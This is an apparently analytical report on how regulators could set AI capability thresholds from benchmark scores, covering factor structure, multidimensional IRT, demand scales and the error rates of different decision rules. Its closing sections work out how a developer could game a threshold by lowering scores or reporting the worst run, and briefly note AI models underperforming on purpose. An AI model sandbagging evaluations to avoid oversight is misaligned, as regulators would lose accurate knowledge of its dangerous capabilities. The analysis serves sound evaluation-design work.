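*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.002) between scores on VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning from video, and BLINK, which tests perception across several images. Among models of equal general capability, the correlation was −0.36. This result was unusual in the study, where about half of the agreement between benchmarks came from general capability. A model's results on ordinary benchmarks also predicted its overall standing on the physical ones very well.

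### Epoch's second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a second component in benchmark scores, after general capability. This component gives positive weight to agentic benchmarks, such as operating a computer or doing office tasks, and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague recognised this seemingly odd mixture of skills as a description of Anthropic's Claude models. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

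The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores. But it matches Anthropic's known focus on agentic programming, which makes it easier to believe than a pattern with no obvious meaning.

Epoch AI uses this result to compare two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve broadly because customers want many abilities and developers pay to develop them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Claude is strong at agentic programming without being exceptional at mathematics.

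The distinction is a version of the one between *g* as a cause and *g* as a summary, and it affects how long a threshold will last. If the contingent explanation is right, the general factor partly reflects which models the market leads developers to build. It could weaken if a developer built a specialist in chemistry or cyberattacks, and past data can't rule that out. Both explanations are probably partly true, because training on one task does help with others, but a regulator can't rely on the deep explanation.

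Zhu tested how much a single score misses. He removed one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its results from the others, using either one general index or three factors. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, the general index explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%. The three factors also did better on average for the other eight benchmarks. But this advantage held only for linear prediction methods. It reversed for decision-tree methods, which predicted less accurately overall.

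Standard tests for the number of factors found only one in the same data. Zhu explains that these tests detect a second factor only if it stands out clearly from chance, while smaller regularities can still improve prediction. One researcher can therefore report that AI models have one factor, and another that one score is not enough, without either being mistaken. An extended version of Epoch's index already scores models on four abilities instead of one.

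For safety, the size of the prediction error matters more than the number of factors. Even though the general index explained 77% of the variance, its predictions of a model's result on the omitted benchmark were typically off by almost half a standard deviation. If that benchmark were a test of dangerous skills that nobody had run, a regulator would have to allow for an error of that size in either direction.

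### From correlation to incomparable pairs

We can use the correlation between two scores to calculate the expected number of incomparable pairs of models. Suppose hacking and biology scores are both normally distributed and correlate at *r*. For two models picked at random, let *X* be the first model's hacking score minus the second's, and *Y* the same difference in biology, each divided by its standard deviation. The models are incomparable when *X* and *Y* have opposite signs.

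These differences also correlate at *r*, so *Y* equals *rX* + √(1 − *r*²)*Z*, where *Z* is independent of *X* and has the same distribution. If we plot *X* on one axis and *Z* on the other, the cloud of possible points is circular, and every direction from the centre is equally likely. The line *X* = 0 separates the cases where the first model leads in hacking from those where it trails. The line *Y* = 0 does the same for biology. The two lines cross at an angle of arccos(*r*), and the signs differ only in the two opposite wedges between them. Together these wedges take up 2 arccos(*r*) of the full circle's 2π, which gives:

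probability that a pair is incomparable = arccos(*r*)/π

When two tests correlate at *r* = 0.82, the average in Krakauer's full data, about 19% of model pairs are incomparable. At *r* = 0.43, the figure for his most recent models, the share is 36%. For unrelated tests it is 50%, so VSI-Bench and BLINK should leave about half of all pairs unranked.

An analyst who has the actual scores doesn't need the formula's assumption of bell curves. For two tests with no ties, the share of incomparable pairs is exactly (1 − τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement between two rankings that Hobbhahn and colleagues used.

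Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between model rankings on benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between rankings on benchmarks in different categories. By the formula, roughly a fifth of model pairs would be incomparable on two tests of the same kind, and a quarter on two tests of different kinds. The shares are probably higher for current models because, as Epoch AI notes, correlations are inflated when benchmarks cover models released years apart.

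Longer lists of skills leave far more pairs of models unranked. There is a simple exact result when every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Suppose one model's lead over another on each test is the sum of a general part, *G*, the same on every test, and a specific part, *E*, drawn separately for each test from the same distribution as *G*. The two parts then contribute equally, so the correlation is 0.5.

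The first model leads on all *d* tests exactly when *G* is larger than −*E* on every test. Because leads and deficits of the same size are equally likely, *G* and the *d* values of −*E* are *d* + 1 independent draws from one distribution. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so *G* is the largest with probability 1/(*d* + 1). The chance that the first model trails on every test is the same. The share of pairs that can be ranked is therefore 2/(*d* + 1), which is two thirds for two tests, 40% for four and 18% for ten.

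Other correlations require numerical calculation. The table gives results for normally distributed scores when all pairs of tests have the same correlation.

| Correlation between tests | First component's share, ten tests | Incomparable pairs, two tests | Incomparable pairs, ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 20% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 14% | 38% |

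When tests correlate at 0.5, the general factor is about as strong as it is in people, and more than four fifths of pairs of models are incomparable on ten tests. When they correlate at 0.8, the factor is stronger than in most studies of AI models, but more than half of the pairs are still incomparable. Zhu's 12 benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79. If all 12 correlated with each other at 0.8, about 57% of random pairs would be incomparable.

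A strong general factor can easily coexist with frequent incomparability. A component's share of the variance measures how much of the overall spread in scores lies along one line. Dominance is a much stricter condition, because a model that leads on even one test, by any margin, is not dominated, no matter how many other tests it loses.

Real data will not match these figures exactly. Some leads are only noise, so better tests would remove some of the incomparable pairs. Real correlations also differ between pairs of tests. But the calculation explains how the first component in the Joint Research Centre table could account for 69% of the variance while 19 of the 45 pairs among the table's top ten models were incomparable.

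### What the general factor does near a threshold

In a random pair of models, one is usually clearly stronger. This is less true of models near a cut-off on a general score, because their totals are similar. If every component of the score has a positive weight, two models with the same total but different profiles are incomparable, because each must be ahead of the other on at least one component. This holds however highly the components are correlated.

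The profiles do differ less when the correlation, *r*, is higher. If two tests have the same standard deviation, *s*, the gap between a model's two scores has a standard deviation of *s*√(2(1 − *r*)). Suppose hacking and biology both have a standard deviation of 20 points. The gap's standard deviation is then 12 points if *r* is 0.82 and about 21 points if it is 0.43. About one model in 20 would be more than 24 points better at one skill than at the other with the higher correlation, and about one in four with the lower. If scores are normally distributed, these proportions are the same at every level of the equal-weight average, including at the cut-off.

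This is a better test of whether a general score is good enough than the share of variance. If gaps of 24 points would not change which safeguards a model needs, a general score may be adequate even though many pairs of models are incomparable. But if a gap of ten points could separate a model that helps with a weapon from one that doesn't, even a correlation of 0.82 is too low.

These studies leave that question open for dangerous skills because they used ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, programming and office work. The correlation between exploiting software flaws and troubleshooting a virology experiment could be higher or lower than the correlations among those benchmarks, especially now that some developers deliberately hold back one of the two skills. A regulator could find out by giving the current leading models the same hacking and biology tests. Testing ten models would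 give 45 pairs, enough to count the incomparable pairs and see how large their gaps are, but ten models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

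## What multidimensional measurement can recover

A benchmark score usually reflects more than one ability. A question about how a virus mutates may require knowledge of biology, careful reading and some arithmetic, and a model that lacks any one of these can fail it. Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) is a method for trying to infer these separate abilities from models' answers. If this worked, a regulator could set thresholds on the abilities and keep those thresholds when particular tests became outdated.

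### From one ability to several

As in the Epoch Capabilities Index, ordinary IRT gives each model a single ability, θ, and its chance of answering a question correctly is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ is the logistic curve, *b* the question's difficulty and *a* its slope. MIRT gives each model a list of abilities and each question a list of weights, which determine how much each ability counts for that question. The compensatory formula adds the weighted abilities inside the curve. With two abilities, it is

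P = σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *d*),

where *d* is the question's overall difficulty. The noncompensatory formula works out a chance of success for each ability and multiplies them:

P = σ(*a*₁(θ₁ − *b*₁)) × σ(*a*₂(θ₂ − *b*₂)).

The table applies both to a question with weights of 1 and difficulties of 0.

| Abilities | Compensatory | Noncompensatory |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50% | 25% |
| (2, −2) | 50% | 10% |
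| (1, 1) | 88% | 53% |
| (4, −1) | 95% | 26% |

The compensatory formula gives (2, −2) and (0, 0) the same result, because both add up to zero. It also ranks (4, −1) above (1, 1), while the noncompensatory formula ranks it far below. Under the noncompensatory formula, a model needs more than about −1.1 on each ability to have a 25% chance of success, however strong it is on the other.

The formula describes how abilities produce test results and does not determine the threshold rule. A regulator could estimate hacking and biology abilities with the compensatory formula and then apply a conjunctive rule to the estimates.

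Benchmark scores are weak evidence of which formula suits a dangerous task. If half of a benchmark's questions test programming and half test biology, strength in either raises the average, so the benchmark looks compensatory. But an attack that needs both skills on every attempt would still follow the noncompensatory formula.

### What one score measures when there are several abilities

If models have several abilities and an analyst estimates only one, the estimate is a weighted blend of them, which psychometricians call the reference composite. Its weights depend on the questions in the pool.

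Each question's weights form a vector in the space of abilities. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) explains that the vector's direction shows which abilities the question draws on, and its length shows how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The psychometrician Ming-Mei Wang showed in the 1980s that a model fitted with only one ability roughly follows the main direction of the whole question pool. If the abilities are uncorrelated and equally spread out, that direction is the leading eigenvector of AᵀA, where each row of the matrix A contains one question's weights.

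Suppose a pool has questions of two types. Hacking questions have weights of 2 on hacking and 1 on biology, and biology questions have the reverse. With ten of each, the composite weights the two abilities equally. If someone adds 20 more hacking questions, the weight on hacking rises to 59%. If the 20 new questions are about biology instead, it falls to 41%. Treating the invented scores of model A, at (80, 40), and model B, at (50, 65), as their true abilities, and keeping the cut-off of 58, gives these results:

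| Questions in the pool | Weight on hacking | A | B | Over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hacking, 10 biology | 0.50 | 60.0 | 57.5 | A |
| 30 hacking, 10 biology | 0.59 | 63.6 | 56.1 | A |
| 10 hacking, 30 biology | 0.41 | 56.4 | 58.9 | B |

Adding biology questions moved the threshold, even though neither model changed and nobody decided that biology should matter more. Someone may have added the questions only because they were easy to write.

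The results also depend on which models are tested. The ADeLe Team, who favour fixed scales, point out that statistical methods find an ability only if models differ in it. If every current model has an ability, or none has it, it produces no variation in scores and no factor appears. A fit to existing models therefore can't provide an axis for an ability that first appears later. This is a serious limitation for safety policies, because their most important thresholds concern things that no model could do when the company wrote them.

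### Axes that can turn

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that with one ability, only the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Neither affects how models rank. With several abilities, the choice of axes is also arbitrary. Suppose one model has abilities (3, 1) and another has (1, 2). They are incomparable because each is stronger in one ability. An analyst could also describe them by the sum and difference of their abilities, which gives (4, 2) and (3, −1). The first model is then higher on both axes, so it dominates the second. If the analyst adjusts the questions' weights to match, the compensatory formula predicts the same chance of success on every question, so the analyst can't tell from the answers which description is right.

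Whether one model dominates another can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. More ability should never hurt performance, so one partial remedy is to forbid negative weights. In this example, that rules out the "difference" axis if the pool contains questions that test only one ability, because such questions would need a negative weight on it. When every question mixes abilities, several sets of axes may still be possible.

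A better remedy is to fix the meaning of each axis in advance. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to list the skills that each of 9,523 benchmark questions requires, and grouped the results into 100 named skills. It then estimated those skills for 3,811 models, counting each question only towards the skills matched to it. Repeated runs from different random starting points gave nearly the same ability estimates, with an average correlation of 0.96.

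For comparison, they trained a model with freely fitted abilities. Its runs had a correlation of about zero. Even after the best possible rotation, the correlation rose only to between 0.10 and 0.43, depending on the number of abilities, so turning axes explained only part of the disagreement. The free version was somewhat better at predicting answers to new questions, with an AUC of about 0.75 to the named skills' 0.72. (AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.)

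For a threshold, stability is worth that small loss. But Arda and colleagues used the same list of skills in every run, so the 0.96 does not show that a different list would give similar profiles. Three engineers checked 780 of the matches between skills and questions, and a majority accepted 84% of them.

### Few models and many gaps

Estimating each extra ability requires data. A question with a slope of 1 is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of success, but it still contributes only 0.25 units of statistical information. The standard error of an ability estimate is at least one divided by the square root of the total information, so ten such questions leave a standard error of at least 0.63. For a model with an estimated 50% chance of success, the 95% confidence interval would then run from 22% to 78%. A hundred questions would narrow it to about 40% to 60%.

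Developers can learn much more when every model answers every question. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their version of MIRT has one ability that counts on every question and several others that count to varying degrees. Given a new model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, it predicted the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than seven percentage points, which fell below six after 128 questions. It did better than a one-ability version, which is good evidence that the extra abilities carry real information.

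The savings come partly from assuming that a new model resembles earlier ones. Krumdick and colleagues start each estimate from the average abilities of known models and the correlations between them, and they choose questions that should help predict performance on many tasks at once. Both choices make sense for estimating typical performance, but a model that specializes in one dangerous field could look ordinary until some of the questions happened to cover that field. An average error of seven points can also include a much larger error on the one task a regulator cares about.

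### Correct answers that lower an estimate

*Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (Hooker, Finkelman and Schwartzman, 2009) describes how getting one more question right can lower the estimate of one of a test-taker's abilities.

A model can score at least as well as its predecessor on every test and still get a lower estimate for one ability. Suppose one test depends only on programming ability, θ₁, and another depends equally on programming ability and biology ability, θ₂, so the expected scores are σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₁ + θ₂). A model scores 50% on both, which puts both estimated abilities at 0. Its successor scores 73% on the programming test and still 50% on the mixed one. The successor's estimated programming ability is 1, so its estimated biology ability has to be −1 for the sum to stay at 0.

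This inference is reasonable, because if the successor is better at programming but does no better on the mixed test, it is probably worse at biology. But the inference is hard to defend as a rule for deciding which models cross a threshold. With a biology cut-off at −0.5, the older model would be above the cut-off and the successor below it, because the successor answered more programming questions correctly. A threshold on estimated abilities can therefore be upward closed in the abilities but not in the test results, which are the only things we observe.

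Hooker and colleagues proved that compensatory models with mixed questions are bound to produce such cases when analysts fit them by maximum likelihood, the standard method. They questioned whether MIRT should be used to score high-stakes tests at all. The problem disappears if each question measures one ability and the analyst estimates each ability separately, but such questions are hard to find.

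### Four abilities and nine human baselines

In August 2026, one team extended Epoch's index to measure four abilities and placed nine groups of people on the same scales, from average adults to committees of experts. A single index had failed to fit both people and models, because most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

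The team used the compensatory formula with positive weights and named each ability after the benchmarks that drew on it most purely. The four abilities are fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks such as software projects), and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). The four-ability model predicted left-out scores far better than a one-ability model fitted to the same data. The team tried the noncompensatory formula too, but the calculation did not converge.

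The table of scores was 94% empty. The method had to estimate four abilities for each model or human group from an average of about six scores. At first, repeated runs produced two different sets of abilities. The team then added two assumptions. The first was that some human groups are at least as good as others on every ability, so that an expert is never worse than a skilled generalist. The second was that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last. All the runs agreed on the four abilities only when both assumptions were included.

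Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six, and both placements fitted the scores equally well. In six runs, the best models had just reached the level of a skilled generalist at agentic work and had probably overtaken the average person at abstract puzzles. In the other four, the models were close to passing every human group at agentic work but still behind the average person at puzzles. Where a threshold at "the level of a skilled generalist" fell would depend on which set of runs a regulator believed.

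The assumption about new releases is also awkward for regulation, because a model could get a higher estimate than another with identical scores just because it has a longer line of predecessors. The assumption makes sense for forecasting, and strong data can override it.

Scientific knowledge is the ability closest to the usual worries about weapons, and on this axis every model since 2023 is above all the human groups. A threshold at expert level would have caught every one of them, including many that nobody thinks could help build a weapon. The best model scored 88% on a biology test of hazardous knowledge, against 61% for an expert, and 81% on the chemistry version, against 43%. The team attributes this to the tests rewarding breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. Comparing models with humans makes the axis easier to understand, but it doesn't show where danger begins.

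### Thirty-five mathematical abilities

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied a single subject, mathematics, in finer detail. They divided it into 35 abilities. Some are areas of knowledge, such as algebra, and others are ways of thinking, such as solving problems in several steps. A language model matched the abilities to the questions in three benchmarks, and experts reviewed the list of abilities and spot-checked a tenth of the matches. The team then estimated an ability profile for each of 41 models.

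The benchmarks' 2,599 questions cover the 35 abilities very unevenly. One ability comes up in about six out of ten questions, two never come up, and only 19 have more than ten questions in every benchmark. For 14 of those 19, models that ranked high on the ability in one benchmark also tended to rank high in the others, with correlations above 0.5 for every pair of benchmarks. This is encouraging for those 14 abilities, but the other 21 still lack a dependable measurement.

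Zhang and colleagues also predicted which new questions each AI model would get right. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.89 for new questions from the same benchmark, and between 0.77 and 0.86 for questions from another one. They compare this with 0.50 for a one-ability model, but they gave every new question the same default difficulty and slope. A one-ability model then has to predict the same chance of success on every question, which guarantees an AUC of 0.50. A one-ability model with an estimate of each new question's difficulty would be a fairer comparison.

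A high AUC also doesn't show that the models' profiles differ in shape. If questions on some topic are hard for every model, each model will get a low estimate for that topic, and those estimates will help predict its mistakes. This would happen even if all 41 models had the same relative strengths and weaknesses and differed only in overall level, in which case every pair could be ranked.

The team repeated the exercise in other subjects, including chemistry, where it used 58 abilities. One of them, "toxicology and safety", is about the closest on the list to a capability that a safety policy would name. But the questions come from a multiple-choice exam, so a model's estimated ability here would be weak evidence of whether it could guide someone through a dangerous synthesis.

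### Scales for what a task demands

A third approach starts with the tasks instead of the models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, attention, and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with sample tasks for each level. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 tasks from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people agreed on.

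In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) give the levels a meaning outside the data by tying each step up a level to a tenfold increase in the number of people needed to find one who can do the task. At level 4, a group of 10,000 people should have about a 95% chance of including somebody who succeeds. If people succeed independently, roughly one person in 3,300 can do a level 4 task, and about one in 330 can do a level 3 task.

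To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues keep only the tasks on which no other demand is rated higher. They fit a falling logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from 2024, scored 4.3.

This makes the result much less sensitive to the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of the natural-science tasks right. If someone copied the 699 hardest ones 500 times over, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, so its ability would still be 4.3. That figure also wouldn't change when other companies released new models, because the calculation uses only Llama's own answers. According to the supplement, a new batch of tasks could still shift the curve, because tasks at the same level of one demand can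 differ in their other demands.

The ratings predict success fairly well. Each model had its own predictor, trained on each task's 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the task is to guess. The predictors' average AUC was 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, reports "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be the AUC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, not the share of predictions that were right.

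Much of this success has little to do with the abilities a regulator would care about. A predictor that used only how unusual a task was, how long it would take a person and how easy the answer was to guess still reached 0.74 on familiar tasks, but only 0.64 on new benchmarks. The other ratings matter most on unfamiliar tasks, where a safety assessor most needs a prediction.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how abilities combine. For example, they expect a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) to fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0) because its second ability is too low. Subtracting the demands from the abilities gives 1, −2, 3 and 2. With weights of 1, the compensatory formula adds these differences and predicts a 98% chance of success. The noncompensatory formula predicts a 7% chance.

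On real data, the team converted each gap between ability and demand into a chance of success and tried several ways of averaging the chances. A plain average, which lets strengths offset weaknesses, had an AUC of 0.741. A geometric mean, which sorts tasks in the same order as multiplying the chances, had an AUC of 0.738. A mean between the two did best, at 0.757. Strengths seem to partly make up for weaknesses, at least on benchmark questions, but the differences in AUC are small.

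### A threshold that a regulator could write today

Of these three projects, only the demand scales could support a written threshold now. The four-ability index gives two different answers from the same data, and the 35-ability model covers too few of its own abilities. A rule based on the demand scales might read:

*A developer must carry out full biological testing on any model that solves at least half of the published tasks rated 5 or above for knowledge of natural science and no higher on any other scale.*

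This wording uses the success rate at one level because another correct answer can only raise it. An ability score taken from the fitted curve can fall when a model improves, much as in the paradox of correct answers. Strong models may succeed more than half the time at every level tested, so the curve has to be extended to find their score, which is the level where it falls to 50%. Suppose a model solves 80% of level-1 tasks and 60% of level-5 tasks. A logistic curve through those two points gives a score of about 6.7. If the model improves to 90% at level 1 and stays the same at level 5, the curve becomes steeper and the score drops to 5.9. Zhou and colleagues limit this effect by pulling every curve towards zero at an imaginary level 20.

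The 699 tasks at the top level are enough to measure a success rate near one half with a standard error of about two percentage points. A threshold at level 4 could be measured more precisely, since the collection has 2,366 suitable tasks there, but Llama's score of 4.3 suggests that an open model from 2024 would already have crossed it. The regulator would have to freeze the list of tasks, because "5 or above" has no upper limit, and adding harder tasks would lower every model's success rate and so raise the threshold without changing its wording. It would also have to freeze the ratings, since a newer language model might apply the rubrics differently.

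Such a rule could identify which models need closer examination, but not which safeguards they need. The tasks come from ordinary text benchmarks, and none of the 18 scales covers hacking or laboratory work. Some scales have few tasks. The scale for reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions, an ability that could matter for manipulation, has only about 300 usable ones. The ADeLe Team also acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version in March 2025.

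The method could be extended to dangerous skills if experts wrote rubrics for them and rated the steps of known attacks. The ratings would provide the minimal profiles for a list of dangerous combinations. If an attack required level 4 in exploiting software and level 3 in long-term planning, (4, 3) would go on the list. The regulator would still have to choose the success rate that counts as reaching a level. Educational testing conventionally uses one half, which may be too high here because an attacker who can try 20 times without being noticed may need only one success.

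## How each kind of rule errs, and how it can be gamed

Test scores always contain some error, so any threshold will sometimes flag a harmless model (a false alarm) or fail to flag a dangerous one (a miss). How a rule combines scores affects which error is more common and how easily a developer can deliberately get a model under the threshold.

### Ten tests with random errors

Suppose a model takes ten tests whose errors are independent. On each test, the model has a 5% chance of scoring above the cut-off if its true ability is below it, and a 90% chance if its true ability is above it.

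A disjunctive rule, which any one test can trigger, gives many false alarms. It wrongly flags a model that is really below all ten cut-offs 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A conjunctive rule, which all ten tests must trigger, misses many models it should flag. It catches a model that is really above every cut-off only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Averaging the ten scores cuts random error by a factor of √10, or about three. But an average can hide one dangerous strength. A specialist that scores 95 on one test and 50 on the other nine averages 54.5, below a cut-off of 58. Longer tests would only measure that average more precisely.

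Assessors can reduce the first two problems by moving the cut-offs, but each fix has a drawback. If errors are normally distributed, raising each cut-off until a harmless model exceeds it only 0.5% of the time lowers the disjunctive rule's false-alarm rate to about 5%. Each test then detects about 64% of real excesses instead of 90%, and would need about 74% more questions to return to 90%.

For the conjunctive rule to catch 90% of models that are really above all ten cut-offs, each test has to catch 99% of them. Assessors can achieve this by lowering each cut-off by about one standard error, but the rule then has about a 24% chance, up from 2%, of flagging a model that is really above only nine of the cut-offs.

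In practice, errors on different tests are rarely independent, because the same time limit or badly written prompt can lower a model's score on all of them. The table shows what happens if every pair of tests has the same error correlation.

| Correlation between errors | False alarms when any one test is enough | Dangerous models caught when all ten are needed | Random error of the average, compared with one test |
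|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 60% | 74% |
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 100% |

Correlation between the tests' errors makes the disjunctive and conjunctive rules less extreme, but it removes most of the benefit of averaging. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of tests would leave 71% of a single test's error. If one fault lowers every score, all three rules can miss the same model. For example, no way of combining DeepSeek-R1's scores in the Joint Research Centre table would have revealed how capable it was, because it kept running out of space to answer.

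### What research on pass marks has found

Universities and licensing bodies also have to combine several imperfect scores into one decision. A student who passes is like a model that crosses a threshold, so passing an unqualified student is a false alarm and failing a qualified one is a miss.

Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015, *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*) studied 147 medical students at Heidelberg University who had to pass two written exams and a practical one, and could retake each exam twice. Nobody can observe a student's true ability, so the team used a method from Douglas and Mislevy (2010, *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores*). Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger estimated how true abilities were distributed, calculated how often measurement error would change the result, and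 simulated 100,000 sets of scores to include the retakes.

Each exam was fairly reliable, with a coefficient above 0.75 on a scale where 1 means no measurement error. But the combined decision without retakes agreed poorly with students' true ability, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). One reason is that only seven of the 147 students failed, so even a few wrong decisions were a large share of the failures.

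Retakes made the exams much more lenient. With two retakes for each exam, only about half of the unqualified students would fail overall. Möltner and colleagues assumed that students learned nothing between attempts, so the difference came entirely from having more chances to be lucky. Likewise, giving an AI model several attempts and keeping the best score produces more false alarms and fewer misses, which is often what a safety assessor wants. A developer could do the reverse by running a test several times and reporting the lowest score. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of scoring below the cut-off on one run, it has a 27% chance of doing so at least once in three independent runs.

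*Testing in Higher Education* (Yocarini, 2019) used data from real students to simulate a first year at university. Rules that let a good grade partly make up for a bad one failed fewer qualified students and passed more unqualified ones than conjunctive rules, which required a pass in every course. Which rule made fewer errors overall depended on how reliable the tests were, how strongly they correlated and how many retakes were allowed. Yocarini also reports that Douglas and Mislevy found more errors of both kinds under a conjunctive rule than under a compensatory one, with a wider gap when there were more tests.

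McBee, Peters and Waterman's *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems* examines a rule for identifying gifted children. According to Yocarini's review, the rule combined "and" and "or" conditions and missed gifted children more often than it wrongly selected others. Errors increased when the tests were less reliable or less correlated.

These studies compare decisions based on test scores with decisions based on true ability, so they mostly measure the errors that imprecise tests cause. They can't show that an average is the right way to describe danger, because a regulator could measure the specialist's average of 54.5 perfectly and still overlook its score of 95.

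### When an "and" rule should allow some compensation

The psychometrician Frederic Lord found in 1962 that even when students need both of two abilities, it is better to identify those who have both by letting a high score on one test partly make up for a score just below the cut-off on the other than by applying strict cut-offs to both scores.

Suppose an attack requires a true ability of at least 50 in both hacking and biology, and each test has a standard error of 5 points. One model scores 50 on both tests. If assessors know nothing else about it, it has a 50% chance of meeting each requirement and a 25% chance of meeting both. Another model scores 49 in hacking and 90 in biology. It almost certainly meets the biology requirement and has a 42% chance of meeting the hacking requirement. A strict conjunctive rule flags the first model and clears the second, although the second is more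 likely to be dangerous.

So even if a model is dangerous only when it has every ability an attack requires, the rule for test scores need not be strictly conjunctive. A regulator could list those abilities, estimate the chance that a model has all of them, and apply the safeguards if that chance exceeds, say, 20%. This rule would flag both models, but not one that scored 30 and 90, because being good at biology doesn't make the model likely to be able to do the hacking.

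### Hall v. Florida and the limit of 70

US courts have dealt with a scalar threshold on a test score in cases where an error can be fatal. The US Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability. Florida's courts heard evidence of the disability only if the prisoner had an IQ score of 70 or below. Freddie Lee Hall, on death row for murder, had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years and scored between 60 and 80. The sentencing court excluded the two scores below 70 on evidentiary grounds, which left 71 as the lowest.

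In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Florida's rigid IQ limit was unconstitutional. A score of 71 generally indicates an IQ between 66 and 76, with 95% confidence, but Florida treated the score as final. The Court held that a prisoner whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be allowed to present other evidence, such as difficulties in everyday life.

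Under the ruling, a court has to look further when a score is just above 70. This is similar to the "undecided" outcome in the rule based on Sen's ideas. The ruling did not abolish cut-offs, and Hall did not object to states that set theirs at 75 or higher.

The case concerned punishment, so it doesn't bind AI regulators, but its reasoning is useful. The margin of error protected against the worse mistake, executing someone with a disability. For AI, the worse mistake is usually missing a dangerous model, so the zone should lie just below the cut-off. Mistral Large would then get a closer look, because it was only 0.05 below the cut-off in the Joint Research Centre table, and the standard error on GPQA-diamond alone is equivalent to about 0.11 on that scale.

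The U.S. Supreme Court has not settled how to treat several IQ scores from the same person. Joseph Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. A federal appeals court reasoned in 2023 that the lowest score had a standard error of 3 points, so Smith's IQ could be as low as 69, and that this was enough to satisfy the IQ requirement. It later explained that it had weighed all the evidence together. The Supreme Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* in 2026 without answering the question. Justice Sotomayor noted that neither side believed the Constitution required a single formula.

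Relying on the lowest score is a disjunctive rule, and Justice Alito attacked it in his dissent. Suppose someone with a true IQ of 75 takes a test with a standard error of 3 points, and the rule is met if the score minus 3 is 70 or less. The chance of meeting the rule is about 25% with one test, but rises to about 77% with five independent tests. Alito preferred to combine the scores, for example by taking the median or calculating a composite with a smaller margin of error.

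Combining scores helps only if they don't share a flaw. The opinion in *Hall* warns that a faulty test, or one that examiners always give badly, can produce the same wrong score repeatedly. The other evidence therefore needs to be of a different kind. For an AI model, results from real use or from a long project can reveal an error that ten similar quizzes would repeat.

Alito also argued that higher scores are usually more accurate, because anxiety, poor sleep and faking lower a score. Poor prompting, refusals and deliberate underperformance likewise lower AI models' scores. But developers can also raise a model's score by training it on the test questions, so its highest score can overstate its ability.

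### Lowering a score on purpose

The simulations of students assume that people behave the same way under every rule, but a developer that knows the rule may behave differently. The Joint Research Centre formula gave Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a score of 1.108, just above the cut-off of 0.993. The model would drop below the cut-off if it lost about 3.5 points on GPQA-diamond (seven questions out of about 200), 4.4 on MMLU-Pro, 5.0 in mathematics or 5.8 in programming. Hobbhahn and colleagues expected a dishonest developer to choose the benchmark that lowers the overall score most.

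The lower science score would look quite ordinary, because the standard error on a test of that length is also about 3.5 points.

The formula would be much harder for strong models to game, but they could easily avoid it by failing the screen that comes first. The table compares how far the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini, the top model, would have to drop to escape each of three rules. The last rule uses the screen's minimum scores, but meeting any one of them triggers the threshold.

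| Rule | What o3-mini would have to lose |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | About 65 of its 66 points on GPQA-diamond, or 21 points on every benchmark |
| Screen before the formula | Just over 14 points on MMLU-Pro |
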